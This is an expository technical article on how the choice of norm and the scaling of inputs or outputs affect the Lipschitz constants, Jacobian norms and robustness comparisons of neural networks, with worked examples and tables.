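# How the choice of norm and data scale affects Lipschitz constants and Jacobian norms of neural networks

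## Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and the norms used to measure them

A neural network is a function that maps a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, to another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of the network's derivatives at one input, and its norm gives the same kind of factor for very small changes around that input. Researchers use both quantities as signs of robustness (small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged) and of generalization (the network does about as well on new data as on its training data).

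A network's Lipschitz constant and Jacobian norm both depend on how one measures the size of a change. Several reasonable measures give different values for the same network.

### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures a vector's size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The vector (3, 4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4.

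The gaps between the norms widen as the number of entries grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. Brightening every entry by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.55 in ℓ2 and about 31 in ℓ1. Changing a single entry by 0.55 instead gives the same ℓ2 size, but an ℓ∞ size about 55 times as large. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, point out that the ℓ∞ case is especially relevant for images because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount the eye does not notice.

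Now suppose the output is a single number, and its gradient at some input is (3, 4). A small perturbation (a, b) changes the output by about 3a + 4b. How large can that get if the perturbation has size one? Under ℓ∞ both coordinates can move by 1, so the answer is 7. Under ℓ1 the best plan is to spend everything on the steeper coordinate, which gives 4. Under ℓ2 the best direction is along the gradient, which gives 5. These three answers are the ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the gradient. The norm that gives the largest first-order change is the dual norm:

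$$\|z\|_{*} = \max_{\|y\| \le 1} y^{T} z.$$

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is dual to itself. The ℓ1 norm of a gradient therefore measures sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations, not ℓ1 perturbations.

### The Jacobian and its operator norms

For a network f with d inputs and m outputs, the input-output Jacobian J(x) is the m × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For small δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ. A classifier's Jacobian depends on whether its outputs are taken to be the logits, which are the raw class scores, or the softmax probabilities computed from them.

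The operator norm p→q is the largest ℓq size of the output when the input has ℓp size one:

$$\|J\|_{p\to q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q.$$

With one output, J is a single row, the output norm makes no difference, and the operator norm is the dual norm of the gradient. With several outputs, the input and output norms both matter. Lewis (2023), in *A top nine list*, proved a formula for each of the nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The table gives these formulas and their values for the matrix J with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). A "sign vector" is a vector with every entry +1 or −1.

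| Norm | Formula | Value for J |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | largest column sum of absolute entries | 7 |
| 1→2 | largest ℓ2 length of a column | 5 |
| 1→∞ | largest absolute entry | 4 |
| 2→1 | largest ℓ2 length of Jᵀu over sign vectors u | 7.07 |
| 2→2 | largest singular value | 5 |
| 2→∞ | largest ℓ2 length of a row | 5 |
| ∞→1 | largest ℓ1 size of Ju over sign vectors u | 8 |
| ∞→2 | largest ℓ2 size of Ju over sign vectors u | 7.07 |
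| ∞→∞ | largest row sum of absolute entries | 7 |

The 2→2 norm, also called the spectral norm, is 5 because the two columns of J are perpendicular and both have length 5, so J stretches every vector by a factor of 5. The ∞→1 norm is 8 because J maps every sign vector to a vector whose absolute entries add up to 8. It maps (1, 1) to (7, 1) and (1, −1) to (−1, 7), and the other two sign vectors only flip the signs of these outputs.

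The Frobenius norm, another common measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √50 ≈ 7.07 for this matrix. It is not an operator norm, and it equals the 2→1 and ∞→2 norms here only by coincidence.

Six of the nine norms can be computed efficiently. With ℓ1 at the input, the extreme perturbations each change a single coordinate, so it is enough to check each column. With ℓ∞ at the input, the extreme perturbations are the 2^d sign vectors. The ∞→∞ norm doesn't require a search over them, because the best signs can be chosen separately for each row, which makes the norm the largest absolute row sum. But Rohn proved in 2000 that computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard, and Lewis showed that a polynomial-time method for 2→1 or ∞→2 would imply P = NP. Truong and Duong (2026), in *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems*, state more generally that exact computation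 is NP-hard whenever the output exponent is smaller than the input exponent, and also for p→p norms with p other than 1, 2 and ∞.

These results apply to matrices in general, but a classifier's Jacobian is often an easy case. Transposing a matrix swaps the two norms and replaces each by its dual, so the ∞→1 norm of J equals the ∞→1 norm of its transpose. For a classifier with ten classes and 3,072 inputs, J has ten rows, so one can search over 2^10 = 1,024 sign vectors on the output side instead of 2^3072 on the input side.

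### From the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant

Over a region X of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance (strictly a supremum, since no single pair of points need attain it):

$$L_{p\to q}(f, X) = \sup_{x \ne y \in X} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_q}{\|x-y\|_p}.$$

The constant is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is a stated part of the input space. A function can have a finite local constant but no finite global one. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention, the layer through which a transformer mixes information between positions in a sequence, has no finite global constant under any ℓp norm. If one position holds the zero vector, an entry of the Jacobian grows with the variance of the other positions, which is unbounded. If the inputs are restricted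 to a bounded range, the constant is finite but depends on that range.

On an open convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm, with the same p and q. As two points approach each other along a direction v, the ratio above approaches ‖Jv‖ divided by ‖v‖, so the constant is at least the operator norm at every point. It is also no larger than the supremum, because the change in f from x to y is the integral of J along the straight line between them, applied to y − x. The size of that change cannot exceed the largest operator norm on the line times the distance between x and y.

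The second half needs the straight line between the two points to stay inside the region, which convexity guarantees. Without convexity, the result can fail. Suppose the region is a flat ring with inner radius 1, cut along one radius, and f is the angle measured from the cut. The gradient of f never has length above 1, but two points on either side of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by nearly 2π, so the ratio of the change in f to the distance between the points has no upper limit. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) use convexity in the proof but omit it from the statement of the theorem, as Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*.

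Jordan and Dimakis extended the theorem to networks with kinks. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no derivative where the pieces meet. At those points the theorem uses the Clarke generalized Jacobian, which contains the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. Software does not always return a member of that set. For example, if the identity function is written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), PyTorch gives its slope at zero as 2 instead of 1. The networks where this can happen make up a set of measure zero in parameter space, so it rarely matters for trained networks.

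Finding the supremum over inputs is usually harder than computing the norm of a single matrix. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network within a factor that grows almost linearly with the network's size. This holds even for networks with one output, where each gradient norm is trivial to compute. In practice, researchers compute bounds instead. The largest Jacobian norm among many sampled inputs is a lower bound. The product of the layers' operator norms, called the layer-product bound, is an upper bound when the activation functions between the layers have Lipschitz constant at most 1, as ReLU does. This upper bound can be very loose. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The two layers cancel,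 so the true constant is 1, but each has spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4.

### Average case and worst case

The Frobenius norm answers a different question from the operator norms. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive it as the average response to noise. Add to each input coordinate independent Gaussian noise δ with mean zero and a small variance ε. The expected squared change of the output is then

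$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,k} J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_k] = \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The terms with j ≠ k drop out because the noise in different coordinates is independent. The spectral norm, by contrast, measures the largest response to any perturbation of a given ℓ2 length.

The matrix J above maps noise with mean squared length 2ε to outputs with mean squared length 50ε. The typical stretch is therefore 5, which is also the worst-case stretch, given by the spectral norm. A matrix with 7.07 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has the same Frobenius norm, so its average response to noise is the same. Its spectral norm is 7.07 rather than 5 because it responds to only one input direction.

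The two cases differ much more in high dimensions. With one output and 3,072 inputs, the worst perturbation moves the output about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072) as random noise of the same typical length, so a network that is robust to random noise can still be easy to attack.

### Why researchers expect small values to help

For robustness the link runs through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. An attacker has to push the margin below zero, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can fall. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general form. If a network classifies x correctly with margin m(x), and L is its p→p constant on the logits, no perturbation with

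$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{m(x)}{2^{\,1-1/p}\,L}$$

can change the prediction. Take J as a linear classifier with two classes, and an input with margin 2. Under ℓ2 the formula guarantees a radius of 0.283, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Under ℓ∞ it guarantees 0.143, when the true distance is 0.25. So the same theorem can be tight in one norm and give away almost half the radius in another.

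The margin is in the numerator, so reducing the Lipschitz constant gains nothing if the margin shrinks by the same factor. Robust accuracy, the usual empirical measure of robustness, is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found up to a stated size in a stated norm.

The argument is less direct for generalization. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on test data. Learning theory bounds it by the Rademacher complexity of a family of functions, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. Functions that cannot change quickly fit random labels less well. Luo and colleagues derive a bound in which the Lipschitz constant multiplies the largest ℓ1 norm of any input. That term does not shrink as the training set grows, so the bound gives a reason to expect the Lipschitz constant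 and the gap to be related but is of little use for predicting the gap. A network with a large constant may also generalize well, because the bound is only an upper bound.

Luo and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm in their review unless they specify otherwise. They call the general p→q constant non-standard in the mathematical literature, though useful for robustness. The review is also the literature chapter of Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), so the two are not independent evidence that ℓ2 is the convention. The ℓ2 default is poorly suited to image attacks, where perturbations are often measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

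### The number, the ranking and the correlation

A change of metric can alter three things, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Changing the norm almost always changes the measured value. For J, the value ranges from 4 to 8. For wide ReLU networks with random weights, no bias terms and a fixed depth, Dirksen and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant grows like √d under ℓ2 and like d under ℓ∞, where d is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, these growth rates differ by a factor of about 55. Both results are correct, and the difference is harmless in itself as long as everyone states the norm, just as distances can be given in miles or kilometres if the unit is stated.

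The choice of norm can also change how networks rank. Compare J with a second matrix that multiplies its input by 6. J is less sensitive than the second matrix in the spectral norm (5 against 6) but more sensitive in the ∞→∞ norm (7 against 6). The order changes because the matrices differ in their norm ratio, the ratio of two norms of the same Jacobian, which is 7/5 for J and 1 for the second matrix. If every network in a comparison had the same ratio, switching norms could not change their order. The size of the matrix limits how much the ratio can vary. Rescaling the data can also reorder networks if it scales some coordinates differently from others.

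The correlation between sensitivity and an outcome, such as the generalization gap or robust accuracy, depends partly on how the norm ranks the networks. If J belonged to the network with the smaller gap, then in a survey of just these two networks, higher sensitivity would go with a larger gap under the spectral norm and a smaller gap under the ∞→∞ norm. In a survey of thousands, many networks with neighbouring ranks can swap places with little effect on the correlation. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the choice of output as well as the norm. Novak and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian predicted test performance better than the same norm of the logit Jacobian.

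## What changes when only the norm is changed: exact results

If only the norm changes and the networks, data and outputs stay the same, each measured value can change only within exact limits, which depend on the number of inputs and outputs. These limits also determine when two networks ranked by their measured values can switch order.

### How far apart two norms can be

For every vector z with d entries,

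$$\|z\|_\infty \le \|z\|_2 \le \|z\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|z\|_2 \le d\,\|z\|_\infty .$$

The first two inequalities become equalities when z has a single nonzero entry, and the last two when all entries have the same absolute value. So the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm lies between 1 and √d, and it is larger when the entries are more equal in absolute value.

The CIFAR-10 dataset contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. For the ImageNet dataset, networks usually take colour photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

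These factors also apply to Lipschitz constants. If a network has one output, its ℓ∞ constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient, so it lies between 1 and √d times the ℓ2 constant. The same bounds relate the two gradient norms at every input, so they also hold for the maximum over a region and the average over a dataset. For local constants, the region must stay fixed when the norm changes. Switching from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε to an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε enlarges the region, so the result reflects both the new norm and the larger region.

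With m outputs, the output norm has an effect too. Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, list the standard inequalities for matrices, one of which amounts to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\|J\|_{2\to 2} \;\le\; \|J\|_{\infty\to\infty} \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|J\|_{2\to 2}.$$

The ratio reaches its lower limit when the matrix's only nonzero entries form one column of equal values, and its upper limit when they form one row of equal values. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the ratio can range from 0.32 to 55.

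Most of that range comes from the input side, because an image classifier has far more inputs than outputs. But changing only the output norm can matter when networks have different numbers of outputs. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* that the 2→∞ norm of a tall matrix doesn't inherently grow with the number of rows, while the spectral and Frobenius norms do. If a network outputs the same score four times instead of once, the spectral and Frobenius norms of its Jacobian double, while the 2→∞ norm stays the same.

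### Why equivalent norms can disagree about order

Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other, but the choice between them can still matter in practice. Liang and Huang derive fast formulas for the 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms of convolutional layers, and argue from equivalence that computing these norms serves the same purposes as computing the spectral norm.

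All norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, so if the spectral norm of a layer shrinks to zero during training, its 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms do as well. But two layers can still rank differently in two norms, because equivalence only bounds the ratio between the norms, and the bounds can be wide. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image has 65,536 inputs and as many outputs, so the general inequalities allow its ∞→∞ norm to be anywhere from 1/256 to 256 times its spectral norm. If the filters are 3 by 3, each output depends on at most 576 inputs and each input affects at most 576 outputs, which narrows the range to between 1/24 and 24 times the spectral norm.

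Two norms order all vectors the same way only if one is a fixed multiple of the other. Otherwise, the ratio of norm b to norm a is larger for some vector u than for some vector v. If we rescale u so that its a-norm is very slightly below that of v, its b-norm is still above that of v, so the two norms rank u and v in opposite orders.

Here is a small example. Two networks each have four inputs and one output, and both are linear, so each has the same gradient everywhere:

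- Network A has gradient (2, 0, 0, 0).
- Network B has gradient (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A has the larger ℓ2 norm (2 against 1.8), and B has the larger ℓ1 norm (3.6 against 2). The dual of the attack norm measures the response to an attack, so A is more exposed to ℓ2 attacks and B to ℓ∞ attacks. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the attack.

The ℓ2 values here are close, but with many inputs the ranking can reverse even when they are far apart. Suppose one network on CIFAR-10 has a gradient with a single entry of 2,000 and zeros elsewhere, and another has a gradient whose 3,072 entries all equal 1. The first gradient's ℓ2 norm is 36 times as large (2,000 against 55), but its ℓ1 norm is smaller (2,000 against 3,072).

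### A test for whether an order survives

Write r for a network's norm ratio ‖J‖_b/‖J‖_a. Then

$$\log \|J\|_b = \log \|J\|_a + \log r .$$

If the ratio r is the same for every network, changing the norm shifts all the logs equally and preserves the networks' order. If r varies, let r_max and r_min be its largest and smallest values among the networks. Two networks are certain to keep their order if their values in norm a differ by more than a factor of r_max/r_min. The ℓ2 values of A and B differ by a factor of 1.11, while their ratios of ℓ1 to ℓ2 differ by a factor of 2 (1 for A and 2 for B), so the order isn't guaranteed, and it does reverse in ℓ1.

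The table gives the range of the ratio for several pairs of norms. The last two columns give the worst-case r_max/r_min. If two networks' values differ by more than this factor under one norm, their order is the same under the other, whatever the networks are.

| Norm ratio | Possible range | Safe gap, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Safe gap, ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 over ℓ2, gradient of one output | 1 to √d | 55 | 388 |
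| ∞→∞ over 2→2 | 1/√m to √d | 175 | about 12,300 |
| 2→2 over 2→∞ | 1 to √m | 3.2 | 32 |
| Frobenius over 2→2, logits | 1 to √m | 3.2 | 32 |
| Frobenius over 2→2, softmax | 1 to √(m−1) | 3 | 32 |

A similar calculation works for correlations. Suppose that across many networks, the log of norm a has correlation ρ with some outcome, such as the generalization gap. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of log‖J‖_a and σ_r that of log r. If the ratio is unrelated to both the outcome and norm a, switching to norm b only adds noise, and the correlation becomes

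$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma_r/\sigma_a)^2}} .$$

The correlation loses half a percent of its value if σ_r is a tenth of σ_a, and 29 percent if the two are equal.

If the ratio r is related to the outcome, however, the correlation can grow, shrink or change sign. The covariance of the outcome with log‖J‖_b is its covariance with log‖J‖_a plus its covariance with log r. For the sign to flip, the second term must be larger than the first and opposite in sign, which requires σ_r to be larger than |ρ| times σ_a. Changing the norm can therefore reverse a weak correlation across networks with similar sensitivities more easily than a strong one across networks with widely different sensitivities.

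### Frobenius against spectral: a small range

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, of which the spectral norm is the largest. A matrix of rank k has k nonzero singular values, so

$$\|J\|_{2\to2} \le \|J\|_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\|J\|_{2\to2}.$$

The logit Jacobian of a ten-class network has ten rows, so its rank is at most 10 and the factor is at most 3.2.

Taking the softmax probabilities as outputs lowers the maximum rank of the network's Jacobian from 10 to 9. If s is the vector of probabilities, the Jacobian of the softmax function is Diag(s) − ssᵀ, which *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) analyses. Each row of this matrix sums to zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its rank is at most 9. The Jacobian of the whole network is this matrix times the logit Jacobian, so its rank is also at most 9, and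 its Frobenius norm is at most √9 = 3 times its spectral norm.

The ratio can fall anywhere in this range. When all ten classes are equally likely, the nonzero singular values of the softmax matrix all equal 0.1, so its Frobenius norm is 0.3 and its spectral norm is 0.1. When nearly all the probability is split between two classes, the matrix has nearly rank one and the two norms nearly agree. The ratio can therefore depend on how a network's uncertainty is distributed across classes, and may differ between networks. If two networks' spectral norms differ by more than a factor of 3, however, both norms rank them in the same order.

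Nair also proved that the global Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2 in every p→p norm, a rare case where the norm makes no difference to the value. Many earlier papers had used 1 for the ℓ2 case. The absolute entries in row i add up to 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2, so the ∞→∞ norm is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for the 1→1 norm. All the other p→p norms then follow from the interpolation inequality

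$$\|A\|_{p\to p} \le \|A\|_{1\to1}^{1/p}\;\|A\|_{\infty\to\infty}^{1-1/p}.$$

All of these norms approach their shared maximum of 1/2 when two classes each have probability close to one half, but they can differ at a typical input. When ten classes are equally likely, for example, the ∞→∞ norm is 0.18 and the spectral norm is 0.1.

### ℓ1 against ℓ2 gradients: a large range that random gradients do not use

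The worst case is much worse for gradients, with a safe gap of 55 on CIFAR-10. But the gradients at either end of the range are unusual, because the network must respond either to a single colour value of a single pixel or equally strongly to every colour value of every pixel.

Suppose instead that the entries of the gradient behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute entry is then σ√(2/π), so the ℓ1 norm is about dσ√(2/π). The ℓ2 norm is about σ√d. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of

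$$\frac{\|z\|_1}{\|z\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}},$$

which is about 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for ImageNet. From one random vector to another, the ratio has a relative standard deviation of about 0.27/√d, which is half a percent for CIFAR-10. If every network in a survey had gradients of this kind, switching between ℓ1 and ℓ2 would leave the ranking almost untouched.

Randomly initialized networks have gradients of roughly this kind. Dirksen and colleagues proved that at any fixed nonzero input, the gradient of a wide random ReLU network has ℓp norms of the same order as those of a Gaussian vector. This is because the gradient is the first layer's transposed weight matrix times a vector that comes from the later layers. If the later layers and the pattern of active units are held fixed, each entry is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian weights, so it is also Gaussian.

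Training does not guarantee this. If a trained network's gradient has Gaussian entries on a tenth of the input coordinates and zeros elsewhere, its ratio falls from 44 to 14. To rank that network reliably against one whose gradient covers the whole image, the two must differ by a factor of about 3.2, rather than by half a percent. The ranking can therefore change when some networks concentrate their gradients more than others.

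The ratio between two norms of the gradient at a typical input can also differ from the ratio between the corresponding global Lipschitz constants. In the random networks of Dirksen and colleagues with zero biases, the largest entry of the gradient at a fixed input is of order √(ln d), while the gradient's ℓ2 norm is of order √d. Yet the global ℓ1 and ℓ2 constants are both of order √d when the depth is fixed. The global ℓ1 constant is the largest gradient entry over all inputs, so at some input a single entry must be about as large as the gradient's ℓ2 norm usually is. Norm ratios measured from gradients at data points may therefore differ from those computed from global constants, even for the same networks.

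### Making attacks in different norms comparable

So far we have compared A and B under attacks of equal numerical size. But an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 is stronger than an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1, because it can change every input coordinate by 0.1 at once.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how the norm and the size of an attack combine. They consider the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, rather than the class scores. The dual-norm argument, applied to the gradient of the loss and an attack of ℓp size ε, gives their first-order lemma:

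$$\text{increase in loss} \approx \varepsilon\,\|\partial_x \mathcal{L}\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

The damage is the attack size times the dual norm of the gradient. This is exact only in the limit of small attacks, and higher-order terms may dominate for large ones.

To compare norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel fixed. A perturbation that moves all d entries by ε_∞ has ℓp norm ε_∞ d^{1/p}, so they set

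$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with ε_∞ at 0.5 percent of the pixel range, this calibration gives an ℓ2 size of 0.28 and an ℓ1 size of 15.4. For the two small networks with ε_∞ = 0.1, the calibrated sizes and the resulting output changes are as follows.

| Attack | Calibrated size | Gradient norm | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | ℓ1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
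| ℓ2 | 0.2 | ℓ2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The change in B is the same under all three attacks, while the change in A depends strongly on the norm. Calibration doesn't affect which network is worse under a given attack, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

The result for B is an instance of a general rule. If the entries of the gradient share a typical size g, the q-norm is about d^{1/q}g. Multiply this by the calibrated attack size, and the exponents 1/p and 1/q add up to 1:

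$$\varepsilon_p\,\|\partial_x\mathcal{L}\|_q \approx \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}\, d^{1/q}\, g = \varepsilon_\infty\, d\, g .$$

Vulnerability to calibrated attacks grows with the input dimension d in the same way for every p, provided the gradient's entries share a typical size. If the gradient instead has only one nonzero entry, of a size that does not depend on d, vulnerability stays constant for ℓ∞ attacks, grows like √d for ℓ2 and like d for ℓ1.

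Even for well-behaved gradients, p = 1 is a milder exception. An ℓ1 attacker uses only the largest entry, and the largest of d Gaussian entries grows like √(ln d). For CIFAR-10, it is nearly four times the standard deviation. The common growth rate therefore holds only up to a logarithmic factor at p = 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' second argument for the calibration is that it gives attacks in all norms the same signal-to-noise ratio, the ℓ2 norm of the image divided by that of the perturbation. This is true for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not for ℓ1. The best first-order ℓ1 attack puts its whole budget of ε_∞d on one entry, so its ℓ2 norm is √d times that of the calibrated ℓ2 attack. On CIFAR-10 it would have to change one colour value by 15.4, when the full range is 1. The calibration is sensible as a rule about average change per pixel, but it does not keep attacks equally visible at p = 1.

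How does g itself depend on d? In a ReLU network, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all the active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Standard initialization gives each weight mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and a ReLU blocks about half of the signals. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add up the expected squares, the number of paths cancels against the layer widths and leaves 1/d for almost any feedforward architecture. So g is about 1/√d, and the damage is about ε_∞√d. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 input, so a calibrated attack does about 7 times as much damage at initialization. (Their experiments on trained networks, which a later section covers, found ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient norms nearly proportional as well.)

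In these networks the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d, and the ℓ1 norm grows like √d. Dirksen and colleagues found that the corresponding constants grow like √d for ℓ2 and d for ℓ1. Their constants are larger because they scale the initial weights of the first layer by the width of the network instead of the number of inputs, and use larger initial weights in the last layer. Together these choices multiply every gradient by a factor of order √d, so the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 is of order √d in both sets of networks.

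### What no change of norm can alter

When the number of inputs and outputs is fixed, the factors between norms are finite and positive, so changing the norm cannot make an infinite Lipschitz constant finite or a zero one positive.

Dot-product self-attention has an infinite Lipschitz constant in every norm, because Kim and colleagues found an unbounded entry in its Jacobian, which makes every operator norm of the Jacobian unbounded. For inputs restricted to a ball, Luo and colleagues review several finite bounds, which grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs.

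Whether a network's Lipschitz constant is 0 does not depend on the norm, because a zero constant means that the output never changes. Liang and Huang proved that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, suppose a network multiplies a number by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000, applies ReLU again, and multiplies by 1,000. The second ReLU always outputs 0, so the network does too. In every norm, the product of the layer norms gives a bound of one billion, although the true constant is 0.

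The guarantee covers a single network or a set of networks with the same dimensions, but not a sequence of networks with a growing number of inputs, because the factor √d then grows without limit. Whether sensitivity stays bounded as resolution increases depends on the norm. In the initialized networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, for example, a logit's gradient stays bounded in ℓ2 as the images get larger but grows without limit in ℓ1.

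## What changes when inputs or outputs are rescaled

A network's Jacobian has units. If the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are class scores, each entry is in score points per unit of pixel value. Changing either unit changes the Jacobian, even if the network still makes the same predictions for the same images.

### The transformation law

Suppose we replace the inputs x by x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the outputs y by y′ = By. To compute the same thing as before, the network in the new units has to convert x′ back to x, apply the original function f, and convert the result:

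$$f'(x') = B\,f(A^{-1}x').$$

The chain rule then gives the new Jacobian at the same physical input:

$$J' = B\,J\,A^{-1}.$$

Adding a constant to the inputs or outputs, such as subtracting the mean image, has no effect on the Jacobian.

The simplest rescaling multiplies every input by the same factor. Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, and many programs divide them by 255 first. Going from the 0–1 scale to the 0–255 scale means A = 255·I, so every norm of the Jacobian shrinks by a factor of 255. By comparison, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms differ by at most a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10. The rescaling is harmless if all networks in a comparison use the same scale, since it multiplies all their values by the same number.

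Rescaling the inputs amounts to choosing a different norm. By the definition of the operator norm,

$$\|JA^{-1}\|_{p\to q} = \max_{\|Av\|_p \le 1} \|Jv\|_q ,$$

so using the ℓp norm on the new inputs is the same as keeping the old inputs and measuring each perturbation v by ‖Av‖_p. If A is a multiple of the identity, the new norm is a multiple of the old one and cannot reorder networks. Any other A changes the shape of the unit ball, and the ranking may change with it.

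The most common example is per-channel standardization, which subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. J′ is therefore J with each column multiplied by the standard deviation of its channel. For CIFAR-10 on the 0–1 scale, the standard deviations are about 0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue, so Jacobian norms fall to about a quarter of their former values. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε in standardized units is an ellipsoid in pixel units, and its half-width along each axis is ε times the standard deviation of that axis's channel.

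The ellipsoid is nearly a ball, so the ranking barely changes. Multiplying the columns by numbers between 0.243 and 0.262 multiplies any of the norms used here by a factor in that range, so two networks whose norms differ by more than 8 percent always keep their order. The rescaling matters more for attack sizes, because an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 in pixel units has a size of 0.12 to 0.13 in standardized units, depending on the channel. Entering 8/255 directly into code that works on standardized images therefore tests the network against an attack about a quarter of the intended size.

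Standardizing every pixel separately can distort the ball much more, because some pixels vary far less than others. In images of handwritten digits, for instance, pixels near the edge are almost always black.

Networks A and B from the previous section (no relation to the matrices A and B) show how uneven scaling can reverse a ranking. Their gradients are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). If we multiply the first input by 10, say by recording it in millimetres instead of centimetres, the first entry of each gradient falls by a factor of 10:

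| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm in the old units | 2 | 1.8 |
| ℓ2 norm with the first input multiplied by 10 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| ℓ1 norm in the old units | 2 | 3.6 |
| ℓ1 norm with the first input multiplied by 10 | 0.2 | 2.79 |

The rescaling changes A from the more sensitive network in ℓ2 to the much less sensitive one, although neither network's behaviour has changed. In ℓ1, A is the less sensitive network both before and after. The two norms therefore give the same ranking only after the rescaling, so whether a ranking holds under both norms may depend on the units.

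### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant c does not change which logit is largest, so the network's predictions stay the same. It multiplies the logit Jacobian's norm by c, whichever norm is used. The margin and the Lipschitz constant also grow by a factor of c, so the certified radius, which is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, does not change. Multiplying a network's last layer by a positive constant can therefore move the network up or down a ranking by logit Jacobian norm without changing any prediction.

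The same reasoning applies inside a network. The defence in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) passes an image through an encoder and adds random noise to the encoder's output, which certifies a radius R around that output. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius for the image is R/L. Changing L alone gives no advantage, because an encoder with constant L is equivalent to multiplying the image by L and then applying an encoder with constant 1.

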